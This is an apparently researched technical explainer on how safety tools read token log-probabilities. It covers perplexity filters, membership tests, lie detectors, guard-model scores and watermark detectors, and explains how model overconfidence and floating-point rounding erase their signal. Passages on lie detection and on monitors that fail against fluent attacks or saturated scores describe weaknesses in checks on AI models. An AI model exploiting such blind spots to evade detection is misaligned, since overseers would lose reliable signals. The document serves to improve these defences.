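# Reliability of log-probability safety tools when a language model is extremely confident

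## What do safety tools read when they read token probabilities?

Log-probability safety tools judge a text or a model's answer by the probabilities a language model gives to tokens, the words or parts of words it predicts one at a time. Developers use these tools to block machine-made attack prompts, hold back doubtful answers, catch lies, grade content as safe or unsafe, check whether a text was in a model's training data, and recognise AI-written text. Most of the tools compare probabilities, which differ very little when the model is nearly certain of every token because they are all close to one.

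### From logits to log-probabilities

At each position in a text the model computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, write L(y; x) for the logit of token y after the preceding text x. The probability of y is then

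P(y | x) = exp(L(y; x)) / Σ exp(L(z; x)),

where the sum runs over every token z in the vocabulary. The exponential makes each term positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to one. Only differences between logits matter, since adding 5 to all of them multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. With just two candidates, the leader's probability is 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is its lead in logits. A lead of 4.6 gives 0.99 and a lead of 13.8 gives 0.999999. No finite lead gives exactly one.

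Tools seldom use the probability p as it stands. They use one of four quantities that follow from it:

- The log-probability is the natural logarithm of p. It is 0 at certainty and more negative for less likely tokens. Log-probabilities add where probabilities multiply, so their sum over an answer is the log-probability of the whole answer.
- The log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), set the token against all its rivals together. With two candidates they equal the logit lead d.
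- Entropy, −Σ P log P over all candidate tokens, measures how widely the model spreads its probability.
- Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Its minimum is 1, for a text in which the model was certain of every token.

The following values come directly from the formulas, using natural logarithms. Entropy is for two candidates, and perplexity is for a text in which every token has the stated probability.

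| Probability p | Log-probability | Log-odds | Entropy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 2 |
| 0.99 | −0.010 | 4.6 | 0.056 | 1.01 |
| 0.999999 | −0.000001 | 13.8 | 0.000015 | 1.000001 |

The chance of some other token falls from one in a hundred to one in a million between the last two rows, but the log-probability changes by only 0.01, while the log-odds change by 9.2. The log-probability is saturated, meaning that very different cases get nearly the same value at the end of its scale. Log-odds largely avoid this problem.

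Log-probabilities at or near zero are common in practice. In OpenAI's since-archived tutorial *Using logprobs* (2023), GPT-4o mini sorts three headlines into categories. Its chosen labels have log-probabilities of 0.0, −0.00000031 and −0.028, and the first two both print as 100.0 percent. The 0.0 must be rounded, because the same response lists another token at −18.75, a probability of about seven in a billion.

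The tutorial also shows how a few tokens can dominate an average. In one 21-token answer with a perplexity of 1.16, six tokens account for about 96 percent of the total negative log-probability.

### What each tool computes

Some tools use a model to score text from any source. A perplexity filter, for example, scores an incoming prompt and blocks it if its perplexity exceeds a threshold. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested this filter on attack strings that an optimizer had assembled token by token, which have high perplexity because they look like gibberish. They also tested a version that checks windows of ten tokens, which makes it harder to hide a short stretch of gibberish in a long ordinary prompt. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), from Google DeepMind,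 describes the filter as a defence only against prompts that humans cannot interpret, which excludes attacks in fluent prose.

A membership test estimates whether an example was in the training data. The simplest version, used as a baseline in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021), computes the model's loss on the example and labels it a member if the loss is low enough. For a language model, the loss on a text is the average negative log-probability per token, which is the logarithm of the perplexity. A membership test and a perplexity filter can therefore use the same number, but the filter flags text that the model predicts poorly, whereas the membership test flags text that it predicts well. Saturation therefore affects the membership test in the low-loss range, where its positive cases lie.

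Other tools use the token probabilities from a model's own reply. An abstention rule releases an answer only if a confidence score exceeds a threshold. Plaut and colleagues used the probability of the answer letter in multiple-choice questions as the score, and needed only 20 labelled questions to choose a threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, asked the model in a new chat whether its earlier answer was correct, and derived the score from the probabilities of the two option letters.

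A log-probability lie detector asks a model a fixed set of yes-or-no questions after a suspect statement. For each question, it subtracts the log-probability of "no" from that of "yes", then feeds the differences to a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier. For *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) wrote 48 such questions, none about the suspected lie. The differences worked better than plain yes-or-no answers in nearly all their experiments, because they reflect small shifts in probability that rarely change the model's printed answer. By the softmax formula, each difference equals the gap between two logits, so in exact arithmetic it does not saturate.

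A guard model screens content for safety, and a verdict score turns its one-word judgement into a number. *Granite Guardian* (2024), which describes a guard model from IBM, adds up the probabilities of all variants of "yes" among the k most likely tokens and does the same for "no". *SelfGrader* (2026) uses the logits of a small set of number tokens, which are the values from which token probabilities are computed.

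Basic watermark detectors are the exception, because they read no token probabilities. A watermark is a statistical trace that a secret key leaves in a model's choice of tokens. In the green-list design, the key marks part of the vocabulary as green at each position, the generator favours green tokens, and the detector counts them. In the Gumbel-max sampling design, the key gives each candidate token a pseudo-random number, the generator favours tokens with high numbers, and the detector computes a total from the numbers of the tokens in the text. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) notes that both kinds of detector work without access to the model.

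Confidence still weakens watermark detectors, because a token with a probability near one is chosen almost regardless of the key and so provides little evidence of the watermark. Entropy-weighted detectors correct for this, but they need a model's probabilities to do so. *Who Wrote this Code?* (2023) leaves out tokens whose entropy is below a threshold. *An Entropy-based Text Watermarking Detection Method* (2024) gives each green token a weight that rises with its entropy. Sander and colleagues also use continuous weights, from 0.1 to 1, and estimate the entropy with one pass of an auxiliary model, which can be smaller than the generator.

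### Calibration, ranking and false alarms

Researchers judge a confidence score in two main ways, and a score can do well on only one of them. One is calibration, which is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. If a model is calibrated, 80 percent of the answers it gives with confidence 0.8 are correct. Researchers usually summarize calibration with the expected calibration error. To compute it, they sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers.

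Ranking is the ability to put positive cases above negative ones, whatever the numbers themselves are. Its usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) gives the formula for correct and incorrect answers:

AUROC = (1 / (m·n)) Σ a(i, j),

where m and n are the numbers of correct and incorrect answers, and the sum runs over every pair of a correct answer i and an incorrect answer j. The term a(i, j) is 1 if the correct answer has the higher score, one half if the two scores are equal, and 0 otherwise. A value of 0.5 is guessing, and a value below 0.5 means that the score points the wrong way.

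Plaut and colleagues give the example of a model whose confidence is always 0.9 when it is right and 0.8 when it is wrong. The model is badly calibrated, but its confidence ranks every right answer above every wrong one. Conversely, *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) points out that a constant score equal to the model's overall accuracy has a calibration error of zero but is useless for deciding which answers to hold back.

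Because AUROC depends only on order, the probability, log-probability and log-odds of a single token all have the same AUROC, as long as rounding doesn't make different values equal. Scores between 0.9999 and 1 can therefore still rank well, but ties can lower the AUROC. Suppose a detector ranks 90 percent of pairs correctly, and rounding then ties 80 percent of the pairs while leaving the rest as accurate as before. The AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.58.

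A deployed tool also needs a threshold, which determines its false-positive rate, the share of negative cases it wrongly flags. Jain and colleagues found that their filters flagged about one in ten ordinary prompts, which they considered untenable if a flag means refusal. AUROC can obscure this problem because it averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use. On an image classifier, Carlini and colleagues' baseline membership test was right about 60 percent of the time when half the examples were members, but it identified no members at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. Ties make low false-positive rates harder to reach, since cases with equal scores pass or fail together. If 5 percent of harmless cases share the top score with the harmful ones, no threshold can catch those harmful ones at a false-positive rate below 5 percent.

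High confidence can be appropriate, as when a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.999999 as the capital of France. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, gathered factual answers whose average token probability (a geometric mean) was at least 0.95. An instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B gave 5,537 such answers, of which 74.6 percent were correct, and one of Qwen-8B gave 6,965, of which 73.8 percent were correct. On samples of 500 right and 500 wrong answers from this range, the same confidence score had an AUROC of 0.66 for Mistral and 0.72 for Qwen. Discarding the least confident fifth of the full sets raised accuracy to 77.7 percent for Mistral and 79.3 percent for Qwen. Confidence within this range was therefore a weak but real signal of correctness for these two models, which are small by current standards.

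Training can also worsen calibration while barely affecting ranking. Moon compared four families of open models before and after preference optimization, which trains a model towards answers that raters prefer. On multiple-choice questions, the excess of confidence over accuracy grew by 0.093 on average. After Moon rescaled the logits by a single fitted constant, AUROC differed between the two stages by no more than 0.016, because the training had mostly stretched the logits while preserving the order of the cases.

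### Where the signal can disappear

A token probability goes through up to three steps before a tool reads it, and any of them can cause the tool to fail. The model computes a probability distribution, a computer stores the result with a limited number of digits, and, if the model runs on a company's servers, an interface returns some of the numbers.

The distribution itself may carry no signal. The model then gives the same confidence to cases that a tool should separate, and more digits of probability would not help. In an extreme example from *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to flip a coin. It answered "heads" ten times out of ten, five of them after a request for a fair coin, with an average probability of at least 0.999. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, but the measured entropy was below 0.01 bits. The distribution described the model's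 next word and contained no information about the coin's odds. More often the signal is weak but still present, as in the answers that Huang and colleagues examined.

Rounding can erase differences between token probabilities close to 1. Suppose a model gives its top token a probability one billionth below 1 in one case and one trillionth below 1 in another. The chance of a different token is a thousand times larger in the first case, but a standard 32-bit floating-point number stores both probabilities as exactly 1. If there are only two candidate tokens, the top token's logit exceeds the other's by 20.7 in the first case and 27.6 in the second, a difference that any common number format can represent. A tool can therefore preserve the distinction by computing log-odds directly from the logits instead of from the stored probabilities.

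A model's interface may not return all the values the model computes. OpenAI and DeepSeek gave Toney-Wails and Wails only the 20 most likely tokens at each position. The researchers grouped the remaining probability into one "other" token, which makes the computed entropy slightly too low. Plaut and colleagues could not test their logit-based score on two OpenAI models because OpenAI returned probabilities but not logits. A lie detector that subtracts the log-probability of "no" from that of "yes" cannot compute its score when "no" is missing from the returned list.

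An AUROC near 0.5 does not identify which step failed, and the remedy depends on the step. Anyone with the model's weights can recompute the score from all the logits at higher precision. If the new score separates the cases, the fault was in the arithmetic or the interface; otherwise, the score needs to be replaced with another kind of evidence. Researchers have measured uninformative confidence many times, mostly on small open models. Few have run this comparison on a working safety tool, so most statements about rounding and missing values are based on calculations from the formulas.

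## Why do current models give so many tokens a probability close to one?

Current models give many tokens a probability close to one because much of any text is predictable from the words before it, so near-certainty about those tokens is justified. Some training methods also raise a model's confidence in its answers more than they improve the answers' reliability.

### Tokens with only one plausible candidate

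After "Massachus", only one ending makes sense. Closing brackets in code and the second half of a stock phrase are just as predictable. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured how common such predictable positions are in chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer. They ran Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and computed the entropy at more than a million token positions.

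Entropy was below 0.01 at 50.64 percent of the positions, so at about half of them one token had nearly all the probability. If there are only two candidate tokens, an entropy of 0.01 means that the more likely one has a probability of about 0.9987. Only a fifth of the positions had an entropy above 0.672, which corresponds to a split of roughly 60 to 40 between two tokens.

The tokens with the lowest average entropy were mostly word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions. The tokens with the highest were words such as "however", "since", "suppose" and "wait", which open a new step or change direction. Wang and colleagues call these high-entropy tokens forks. They tested the forks' role by changing the temperature, a number that divides the logits before softmax to flatten or sharpen the distribution. Sharpening the distribution at the forks lowered the model's scores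 much more than sharpening it elsewhere. Flattening it at the other positions could turn the output into nonsense.

Short factual answers have a similar structure. Huang and colleagues argue that the model chooses between candidate names mainly at the first token, then gives the rest of the name a probability near one. This helps explain why a few tokens can dominate an average over a whole answer.

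Most of this pattern appears before the reasoning training that current models receive. Wang and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen3-14B, which had learned only to predict text, with reinforcement learning for 1,360 steps. About 87 percent (86.67) of the positions in the highest-entropy fifth were the same before and after, and the entropy of the near-certain tokens hardly changed. These figures come from mathematical text that the models wrote, and the split between high-entropy and near-certain tokens may differ in other kinds of text.

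### What each training objective rewards

In the first phase of training, a model learns to predict text by minimizing cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability of the token that actually comes next. Supervised fine-tuning applies the same loss to example answers. Suppose that A is the right continuation in 70 percent of the cases that a model cannot tell apart, and B in the other 30 percent. If the model gives A the probability q, its average loss is

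−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q).

The loss is lowest at q = 0.7, where it is 0.61. At q = 0.99 it is 1.39, because the rare cases of B then produce a very large loss. Minimizing cross-entropy therefore favors calibrated probabilities, provided that the training data resemble the cases the model will meet. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) makes the general point that minimizing cross-entropy brings the model's distribution as close as possible to that of the data.

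Instruction tuning can make models less well calibrated. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The base models had calibration errors between 4.0 and 10.3 percentage points. Instruction tuning added 13.1 points on average, while accuracy rose by 3.7. Adding the chat template, the markup that separates a user's turns from the model's, increased calibration error by another 2.7 points. With the template, the error was 10.9 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 42.1 for the smallest Gemma 3. In the model pairs that Huang and colleagues compared, post-training also increased confident errors 10- to 35-fold.

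Preference optimization explains part of this change. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. Its loss is

−log σ(βΔ), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

The margin Δ is how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and β is a fixed constant. Huang and colleagues point out that the slope of this loss, −βσ(−βΔ), is negative at every finite margin, so a larger margin always lowers the loss. The decreases get smaller as the margin grows, since the loss is already down to 0.018 when βΔ is 4 and 0.000045 when it is 10.

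As Xie and colleagues note, the loss depends only on relative probabilities, so the margin can grow because the rejected response becomes less likely, even if the preferred response does not approach certainty. The effect in practice depends on the model and the length of training. When Huang and colleagues ran DPO on Mistral-7B for ten passes through the data, the top token's lead over the runner-up rose from 3.61 to 4.51 logits, and accuracy fell from 47.6 to 42.9 percent. If there were only two candidate tokens, that increase would raise the top token's probability from 0.974 to 0.989. On Qwen3-8B, the lead stayed at about 2.2 logits.

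Their remedy caps βΔ, so that increasing the margin beyond the cap no longer reduces the loss. The cap is at most 3.8, and lower where the starting model was uncertain. After eight training passes, Mistral with the cap made 35.3 percent fewer errors at confidence levels of at least 0.95 than Mistral with ordinary DPO. After one pass, the reduction was only 2.4 percent, because the margins had rarely reached the cap.

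Reasoning models usually undergo reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model generates an answer, a program checks it, and the model receives 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer given with a probability of 0.999 costs no more than one given with 0.51. In the example of A and B, the expected reward is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q,

which is highest at q = 1. The same evidence that leads to a probability of 0.7 under cross-entropy leads to certainty under this reward. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes the two practical results: the model may put much of its probability on single outputs, and it gains by guessing when it is uncertain.

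Spreading probability over several correct responses earns just as much of this reward as putting it all on one. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) therefore overstates the result when it concludes that every optimum puts all probability on one correct response. If only one response is correct, though, full certainty about it is the only optimum.

In one experiment, training Qwen3-8B with group relative policy optimization (GRPO) made the model more confident. GRPO is a common method that samples several answers to each question and makes the tokens of the better-than-average answers more likely. On AIME problems, the model's average confidence, computed from token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance of that confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001.

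Reinforcement learning does not necessarily sharpen every distribution, though. In the runs by Wang and colleagues, the tokens with the highest entropy tended to gain entropy. The runs used a variant of GRPO that lets a token's probability rise further in a single update, which mainly benefits tokens that were unlikely before.

### Supervised fine-tuning against reinforcement learning

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of training on tasks that resemble those of a safety tool. Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters answered multiple-choice commonsense questions and labelled prompts as safe or unsafe. The confidence score was the probability of the final decision token, such as "B" or "Unsafe".

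For each task, the models trained on 500 examples from one dataset and were tested on the rest of that dataset and on a second, unfamiliar one. Supervised fine-tuning taught the models to give the label immediately. With GRPO, the models first wrote out their reasoning and received a reward of 1 for a correct label. The table lists calibration errors in percentage points for the 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameter models, in that order.

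| Test set | Before fine-tuning | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (familiar) | 29.9 / 21.0 / 16.8 | 7.4 / 8.8 / 6.0 | 24.4 / 17.0 / 14.8 |
| OpenBookQA (unfamiliar) | 19.0 / 10.7 / 7.2 | 4.6 / 4.8 / 4.3 | 11.5 / 6.7 / 4.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation (familiar) | 16.2 / 24.3 / 17.3 | 3.5 / 5.3 / 3.9 | 12.2 / 11.0 / 10.7 |
| XSTest (unfamiliar) | 23.0 / 18.2 / 15.5 | 11.9 / 8.3 / 6.8 | 20.2 / 12.2 / 13.5 |

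Averaged over the twelve combinations, accuracy was 80.1 percent before fine-tuning, 83.2 percent after supervised fine-tuning and 86.0 percent after GRPO. The average calibration error was 18.2 points before fine-tuning, 6.3 after supervised fine-tuning and 13.3 after GRPO.

GRPO seems to have improved calibration, but Yaldiz and colleagues attribute most of the gain to higher accuracy. A simple calculation supports them. If a model gave every decision a probability of exactly one, its calibration error would equal its error rate, which was 19.9 percent before fine-tuning and 14.0 percent after GRPO. The measured calibration errors are only slightly lower than these figures, so the models' confidence stayed just as high while their accuracy improved.

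The models trained with GRPO reasoned before deciding, while those trained with supervised fine-tuning did not, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the reward from that of the reasoning.

Yaldiz and colleagues next checked whether the models produced any better-calibrated responses before fine-tuning that reinforcement learning could strengthen. They sampled 64 responses to each training question. The share of decisions with a probability above 0.99 ranged from 97.6 to 99.9 percent on CommonsenseQA and from 94.6 to 99.8 percent on the moderation data, whether the decisions were right or wrong. GRPO can only strengthen responses that the model already produces, so it had almost no less confident decisions to reinforce. The researchers expect that a well-calibrated starting model would also drift towards overconfidence, but they did not test one.

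### Why the final token is nearly always certain

To find out why, Yaldiz and colleagues took a question on which the model had chosen one option with near-certainty. They replaced the model's reasoning with text it had written for a different question, which led to a different option, and then let the model choose again.

Decisions flipped to match reasoning borrowed from another question in 92.2 to 99.4 percent of cases on CommonsenseQA and in 92.4 to 100 percent on the moderation data. The new decisions again had probabilities very close to one. If the final probability measured the model's belief about the original question, the mismatch between the question and the reasoning should have lowered it. Yaldiz and colleagues conclude that the final token copies the conclusion of the reasoning. Its probability measures how clearly the text points to a label, which they call extraction confidence,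 and gives little information about whether the label is right.

The decision token is thus another forced token, like the ending of "Massachusetts". Any doubt the model had about the answer came into play earlier, at the forks. The laws of probability make this precise:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(reasoning | question) · P(answer | question, reasoning),

where the sum runs over all the chains of reasoning that the model might write. Suppose that 70 percent of them end in A and 30 percent in B, each with a final token at 0.999. The model's overall probability for A is then about 0.7, but a tool that reads the final token of a single response sees 0.999.

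Confidence in other parts of the response can still help indicate whether an answer is correct. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* compares differently trained versions of one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same mathematics problems, and scores the model's confidence over whole chains of thought. For the version trained with reinforcement learning, a majority vote among sampled answers was right 57.4 percent of the time. Limiting the vote to the most confident tenth of the chains raised this to 62.8 percent. For the version trained by supervised fine-tuning, the same filter reduced accuracy from 59.8 to 54.4 percent, even though confidence during its reasoning was useful for stopping bad attempts early.

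The choice of score may matter here. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* averages the negative log-probabilities of the k most likely tokens at each position. As the top token's probability approaches one, the log-probabilities of the other tokens fall without limit, so this score keeps rising even when the top token's probability can barely increase.

### Repairing the probabilities

Since the doubt is missing from the decision token, Yaldiz and colleagues train that token separately. They use GRPO for all the other tokens and a cross-entropy loss for the decision token. The loss has a target probability of one for the chosen label if the decision was right, and an equal probability for every option if it was wrong. They chose equal probabilities to lower the chosen label's probability without pushing it below another label's, because the decision would then contradict the reasoning.

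The calibration error was 3.1 to 8.4 points lower than with plain GRPO in all twelve combinations of model and test set. Accuracy rose in eight and fell in four. The largest loss was 2.7 points, for the 4-billion-parameter model on CommonsenseQA. Supervised fine-tuning still gave a lower calibration error in nine of the twelve.

One reason for the remaining error may be the form of the loss. Suppose a model is right 70 percent of the time on a certain kind of decision with two options. The average target for the chosen label is then 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, so even a model that minimizes the loss perfectly is overconfident by 15 percentage points. With five options, the target is 0.76. This follows from the formula, but Yaldiz and colleagues did not test it.

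They also tried isotonic regression, which uses labelled examples to fit a rising curve from raw confidence to observed accuracy and leaves the model unchanged. Applied to plain GRPO models, it cut the error on the moderation data to between 4.1 and 4.9 points, lower than the new loss achieved alone. The curve can correct the confidence values, but it can't separate cases to which the model gives the same score. The paper doesn't report AUROC, so it doesn't show whether either method improves the ranking of cases.

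Two papers from March 2026 take other approaches. In one, Xie and colleagues add a round of supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning. They tested Qwen3-4B on seven tasks and measured its confidence by the probability of the class label where there was one, and otherwise by asking the model whether its answer was correct. For open questions, they trained on correct answers the model had written itself. Fine-tuning on the original solutions to a set of school mathematics problems reduced accuracy on that set from 92.5 to 83.1 percent, whereas fine-tuning on the model's own solutions raised it to 94.6 percent.

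AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.879, so the ranking improved along with the calibration. Further training with GRPO on the same data left AUROC at 0.809, and DPO lowered it to 0.785. The main drawback was that accuracy on trivia questions without supporting documents fell from 54.2 to 52.5 percent.

Their data also show that saturated scores can still carry information about accuracy. They sorted the original model's answers to a set of yes-or-no reading questions by confidence and divided them into ten equal groups. Nine groups had an average confidence of 1.000 to three decimals, so their averages differed only in later digits, yet accuracy rose steadily from 64.5 percent in the lowest of the nine to 99.7 percent in the highest. After fine-tuning, average confidence ranged from 0.607 to 0.990 across the groups.

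The wider spread of confidence values in the fine-tuned model makes a threshold usable. In one test, a system looked up documents whenever confidence fell below a set value. Raising that value from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions with a lookup from 25.0 to 30.6 percent for the original model and from 1.6 to 83.5 percent for the fine-tuned one.

Ma and colleagues have the model write a confidence figure after its answer instead of adjusting its token probabilities. The reasoning tokens receive the usual reward for a correct answer, while the tokens of the figure receive a separate reward that increases as the figure gets closer to a target. The target combines the outcome of the single answer with the share of correct answers among all those sampled for the question. Including the share is essential because, if the reward depended only on the absolute gap between the figure and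 single outcomes, a model that is right 70 percent of the time would earn the highest average reward by writing 100 percent.

They argue that one combined reward for accuracy and calibration pushes an overconfident model in opposite directions. They mainly compare their separate rewards with an earlier method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, which *Reaching Beyond the Mode* describes as a reward for correctness minus a penalty for misjudged confidence. On five mathematics benchmarks, the earlier method had a calibration error of 13.9 points, close to the 12.8 points with separate rewards, but its accuracy was 56.5 percent, compared with 60.8 percent.

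The table lists the three repairs, with results averaged over each paper's own tests. "Before" means plain GRPO for Yaldiz and Ma, and the released model for Xie. The tasks differ, so the rows don't show which method works best.

| Repair | What it calibrates | Calibration error, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yaldiz and colleagues: loss on the decision token | Probability of the final label | 13.3 → 8.5 | 86.0 → 86.3 |
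| Xie and colleagues: fine-tuning after reinforcement learning | Probability of a label or of "yes" | 16.3 → 3.4 | 78.2 → 82.0 |
| Ma and colleagues: separate rewards | A written figure | 37.2 → 12.8 | 57.4 → 60.8 |

The second column matters most for a tool that reads log-probabilities. The methods of Yaldiz and Xie change those log-probabilities. The method of Ma and colleagues would require the tool to read the model's written estimate instead.

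Later work has mostly had models state their confidence in writing or added a new output for it. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning has little to explore when a model's stated confidence is always similar, the same obstacle Yaldiz and colleagues found in decision tokens. It fine-tunes the model beforehand to spread out the stated values. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) trains a separate readout of confidence with a calibration loss, and reports gains in both accuracy and calibration on mathematics and code. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) works out which rewards encourage both, since rewarding calibration alone may reduce accuracy.

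### Evidence on larger and newer models

Nearly all of these training experiments used open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and many used only Qwen models. Yaldiz and colleagues tested two kinds of task, and their swap experiment covers only decisions that follow written reasoning. Developers of the largest models publish little comparable evidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviews the public reports on nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and finds no calibration results in any of them, although OpenAI's report on GPT-4 had included some.

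Results on medical questions suggest that not every current model is like the small Qwen models. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) tested six decision models, which supply a probability for the option they select. GPT-6 Luna Decisions gave 979 of its 1,271 answers a probability of at least 0.90, and 2.7 percent of those were wrong. Such high confidence was common in most of the six models and usually justified, but the error rate among these answers ranged from 1.7 to 10.8 percent across models. AUROC over all answers ranged from 0.78 to 0.90.

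## What does computer arithmetic do to a probability close to one?

Computer arithmetic can round a probability close to one to exactly one, which makes its log-probability exactly zero. This happens in one addition in the usual softmax calculation, which a tool with access to the logits can avoid. The logits also contain rounding errors, because most models compute them with only a few digits. These errors barely change a probability close to one, but they change its log-odds about as much as at any other level of confidence.

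### Where the log-probability becomes zero

Let z_max be the largest logit. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by exp(z_max) turns the top token's term into 1 and the term of each rival token j into exp(z_j − z_max). If r is the sum of the rivals' terms,

r = Σ exp(z_j − z_max), over all tokens except the top one,

then the top token has the probability p = 1/(1 + r) and the log-probability −log(1 + r). When the model is nearly certain, r is almost the same as 1 − p, the chance of any other token.

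Computers store probabilities as floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits, so the gaps between neighboring numbers grow as the numbers get larger. A computer can store a number as small as 10⁻³⁰, but the numbers it can store near 1 are much further apart than that. In FP32, the standard 32-bit format, the next number above 1 is about 1.00000012. FP16 and BF16 use 16 bits, which halves the memory a model needs. BF16 covers the same range of sizes as FP32 but has only two to three decimal digits, and its next number above 1 is about 1.0078.

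Computer addition rounds the result to the nearest number that the format can hold. Once r falls to half the gap between 1 and the next larger number, the sum 1 + r rounds to 1, and its logarithm is 0. *Accurately Computing the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* (Blanchard, Higham and Higham, 2020) describes this loss and lists half the gap for each format. The other two columns below are calculated from its figures. The last column gives the top token's lead in logits if it has a single rival.

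| Format | Half the gap above 1 | Log-probability is 0 for p above | Logit lead at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 0.00000006 | 0.99999994 | 16.6 |
| FP16 | 0.0005 | 0.9995 | 7.6 |
| BF16 | 0.004 | 0.996 | 5.5 |

Scores just below these thresholds are also coarse. In FP32, all probabilities between 0.999999 and 0.9999999 map to only eight log-probabilities, and in BF16, all probabilities between 0.9 and 1 map to fifteen.

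The FP32 row applies to many tools. PyTorch, a widely used software library, normally adds up the exponentials in FP32 even if the logits arrive in BF16. It then takes the plain logarithm of the total, which includes the top token's 1. The rounded 0.0 in OpenAI's tutorial is consistent with the FP32 threshold. The 16-bit rows apply to software that does the addition in 16 bits.

A tool can also calculate p accurately but lose the signal when it stores the result. Floating-point numbers are twice as dense just below 1 as just above it, so the thresholds are slightly higher in this case: 0.99999997 in FP32, 0.9998 in FP16 and 0.998 in BF16.

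The order of addition also matters. Suppose that 100,000 rival tokens each have a term of 0.00000005. These terms sum to 0.005, so the top token's probability is 0.995. If an FP32 program starts its running total at 1 and adds the small terms one at a time, each is too small to change the total, and the log-probability comes out as 0. This is a worst case, because graphics processors (GPUs), which run most language models, add many groups of terms in parallel, so most of the small terms are added together before they are added to the 1.

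### Keeping the small term

Most numerical libraries include a function called log1p, which calculates log(1 + r) accurately for small r. Higham (2021), in *What Is the Log-Sum-Exp Function?*, recommends it because forming 1 + r would lose precision. If r is 10⁻⁹, the plain FP32 calculation gives a log-probability of 0, while −log1p(r) gives −10⁻⁹. Even BF16 can store that result, because numbers near zero are closely spaced in every format with a wide range.

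The remedy works only if the tool uses −log1p(r) directly. Many programs instead compute the log-sum-exp (the logarithm of the whole softmax denominator), which equals z_max + log1p(r), and subtract it from the token's logit. Adding z_max to the small log1p(r) term rounds that term again.

In an example from Higham with logits of 1, 2 and 30, the log-sum-exp in 64-bit arithmetic prints as 30.00000000000095. Only the last two digits reflect the probability of the rival tokens. In FP32 the result would be exactly 30, and subtracting it from the top logit would give a log-probability of 0. For any top logit between 16 and 32, this subtraction gives 0 in FP32 once p exceeds about 0.999999. The probability of a rival token at that point is 16 times larger than at the threshold in the table. If the log-sum-exp is in BF16, the log-probability is already 0 at p = 0.94.

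Blanchard and colleagues calculated softmax in simulated 16-bit arithmetic for 2,500 sets of logits from a network that recognizes handwritten digits. Subtracting the log-sum-exp inside the exponential mostly produced larger errors than dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so they recommend division.

They also consider it safe to compute 1 + r when calculating the probabilities themselves, since a tiny r barely changes them. That is right if the probability is the final result, but a safety tool that must distinguish between tiny probabilities of a rival needs r itself.

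Log-odds provide r in a convenient form. Since p = 1/(1 + r) and 1 − p = r/(1 + r), the odds p/(1 − p) are 1/r, and

log-odds = −log r.

This formula has a limit of its own, because exponentials of very negative numbers become zero. In FP32 that happens at a lead of about 104 logits, which is unlikely to matter, but in FP16 it happens at about 17. A safer version subtracts the runner-up's logit z₂ from every rival before taking exponentials:

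log-odds = (z_max − z₂) − log Σ exp(z_j − z₂), over all tokens except the top one.

The first part is the top logit's lead over the runner-up, and the second corrects for the remaining rivals. The runner-up contributes exactly 1 to the sum, so the sum can't be zero. The same formula gives the log-odds of any other token if that token's logit replaces z_max and its strongest rival's logit replaces z₂. Carlini and colleagues use a stable score of this kind in membership inference.

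### Coarse logits

Better formulas cannot restore precision that the logits lack. BF16 has 128 steps between consecutive powers of two, so logits are spaced 0.0625 apart between 8 and 16, and 0.125 apart between 16 and 32. FP16 steps are eight times smaller. Converting a BF16 logit to FP32 afterwards only adds trailing zeros.

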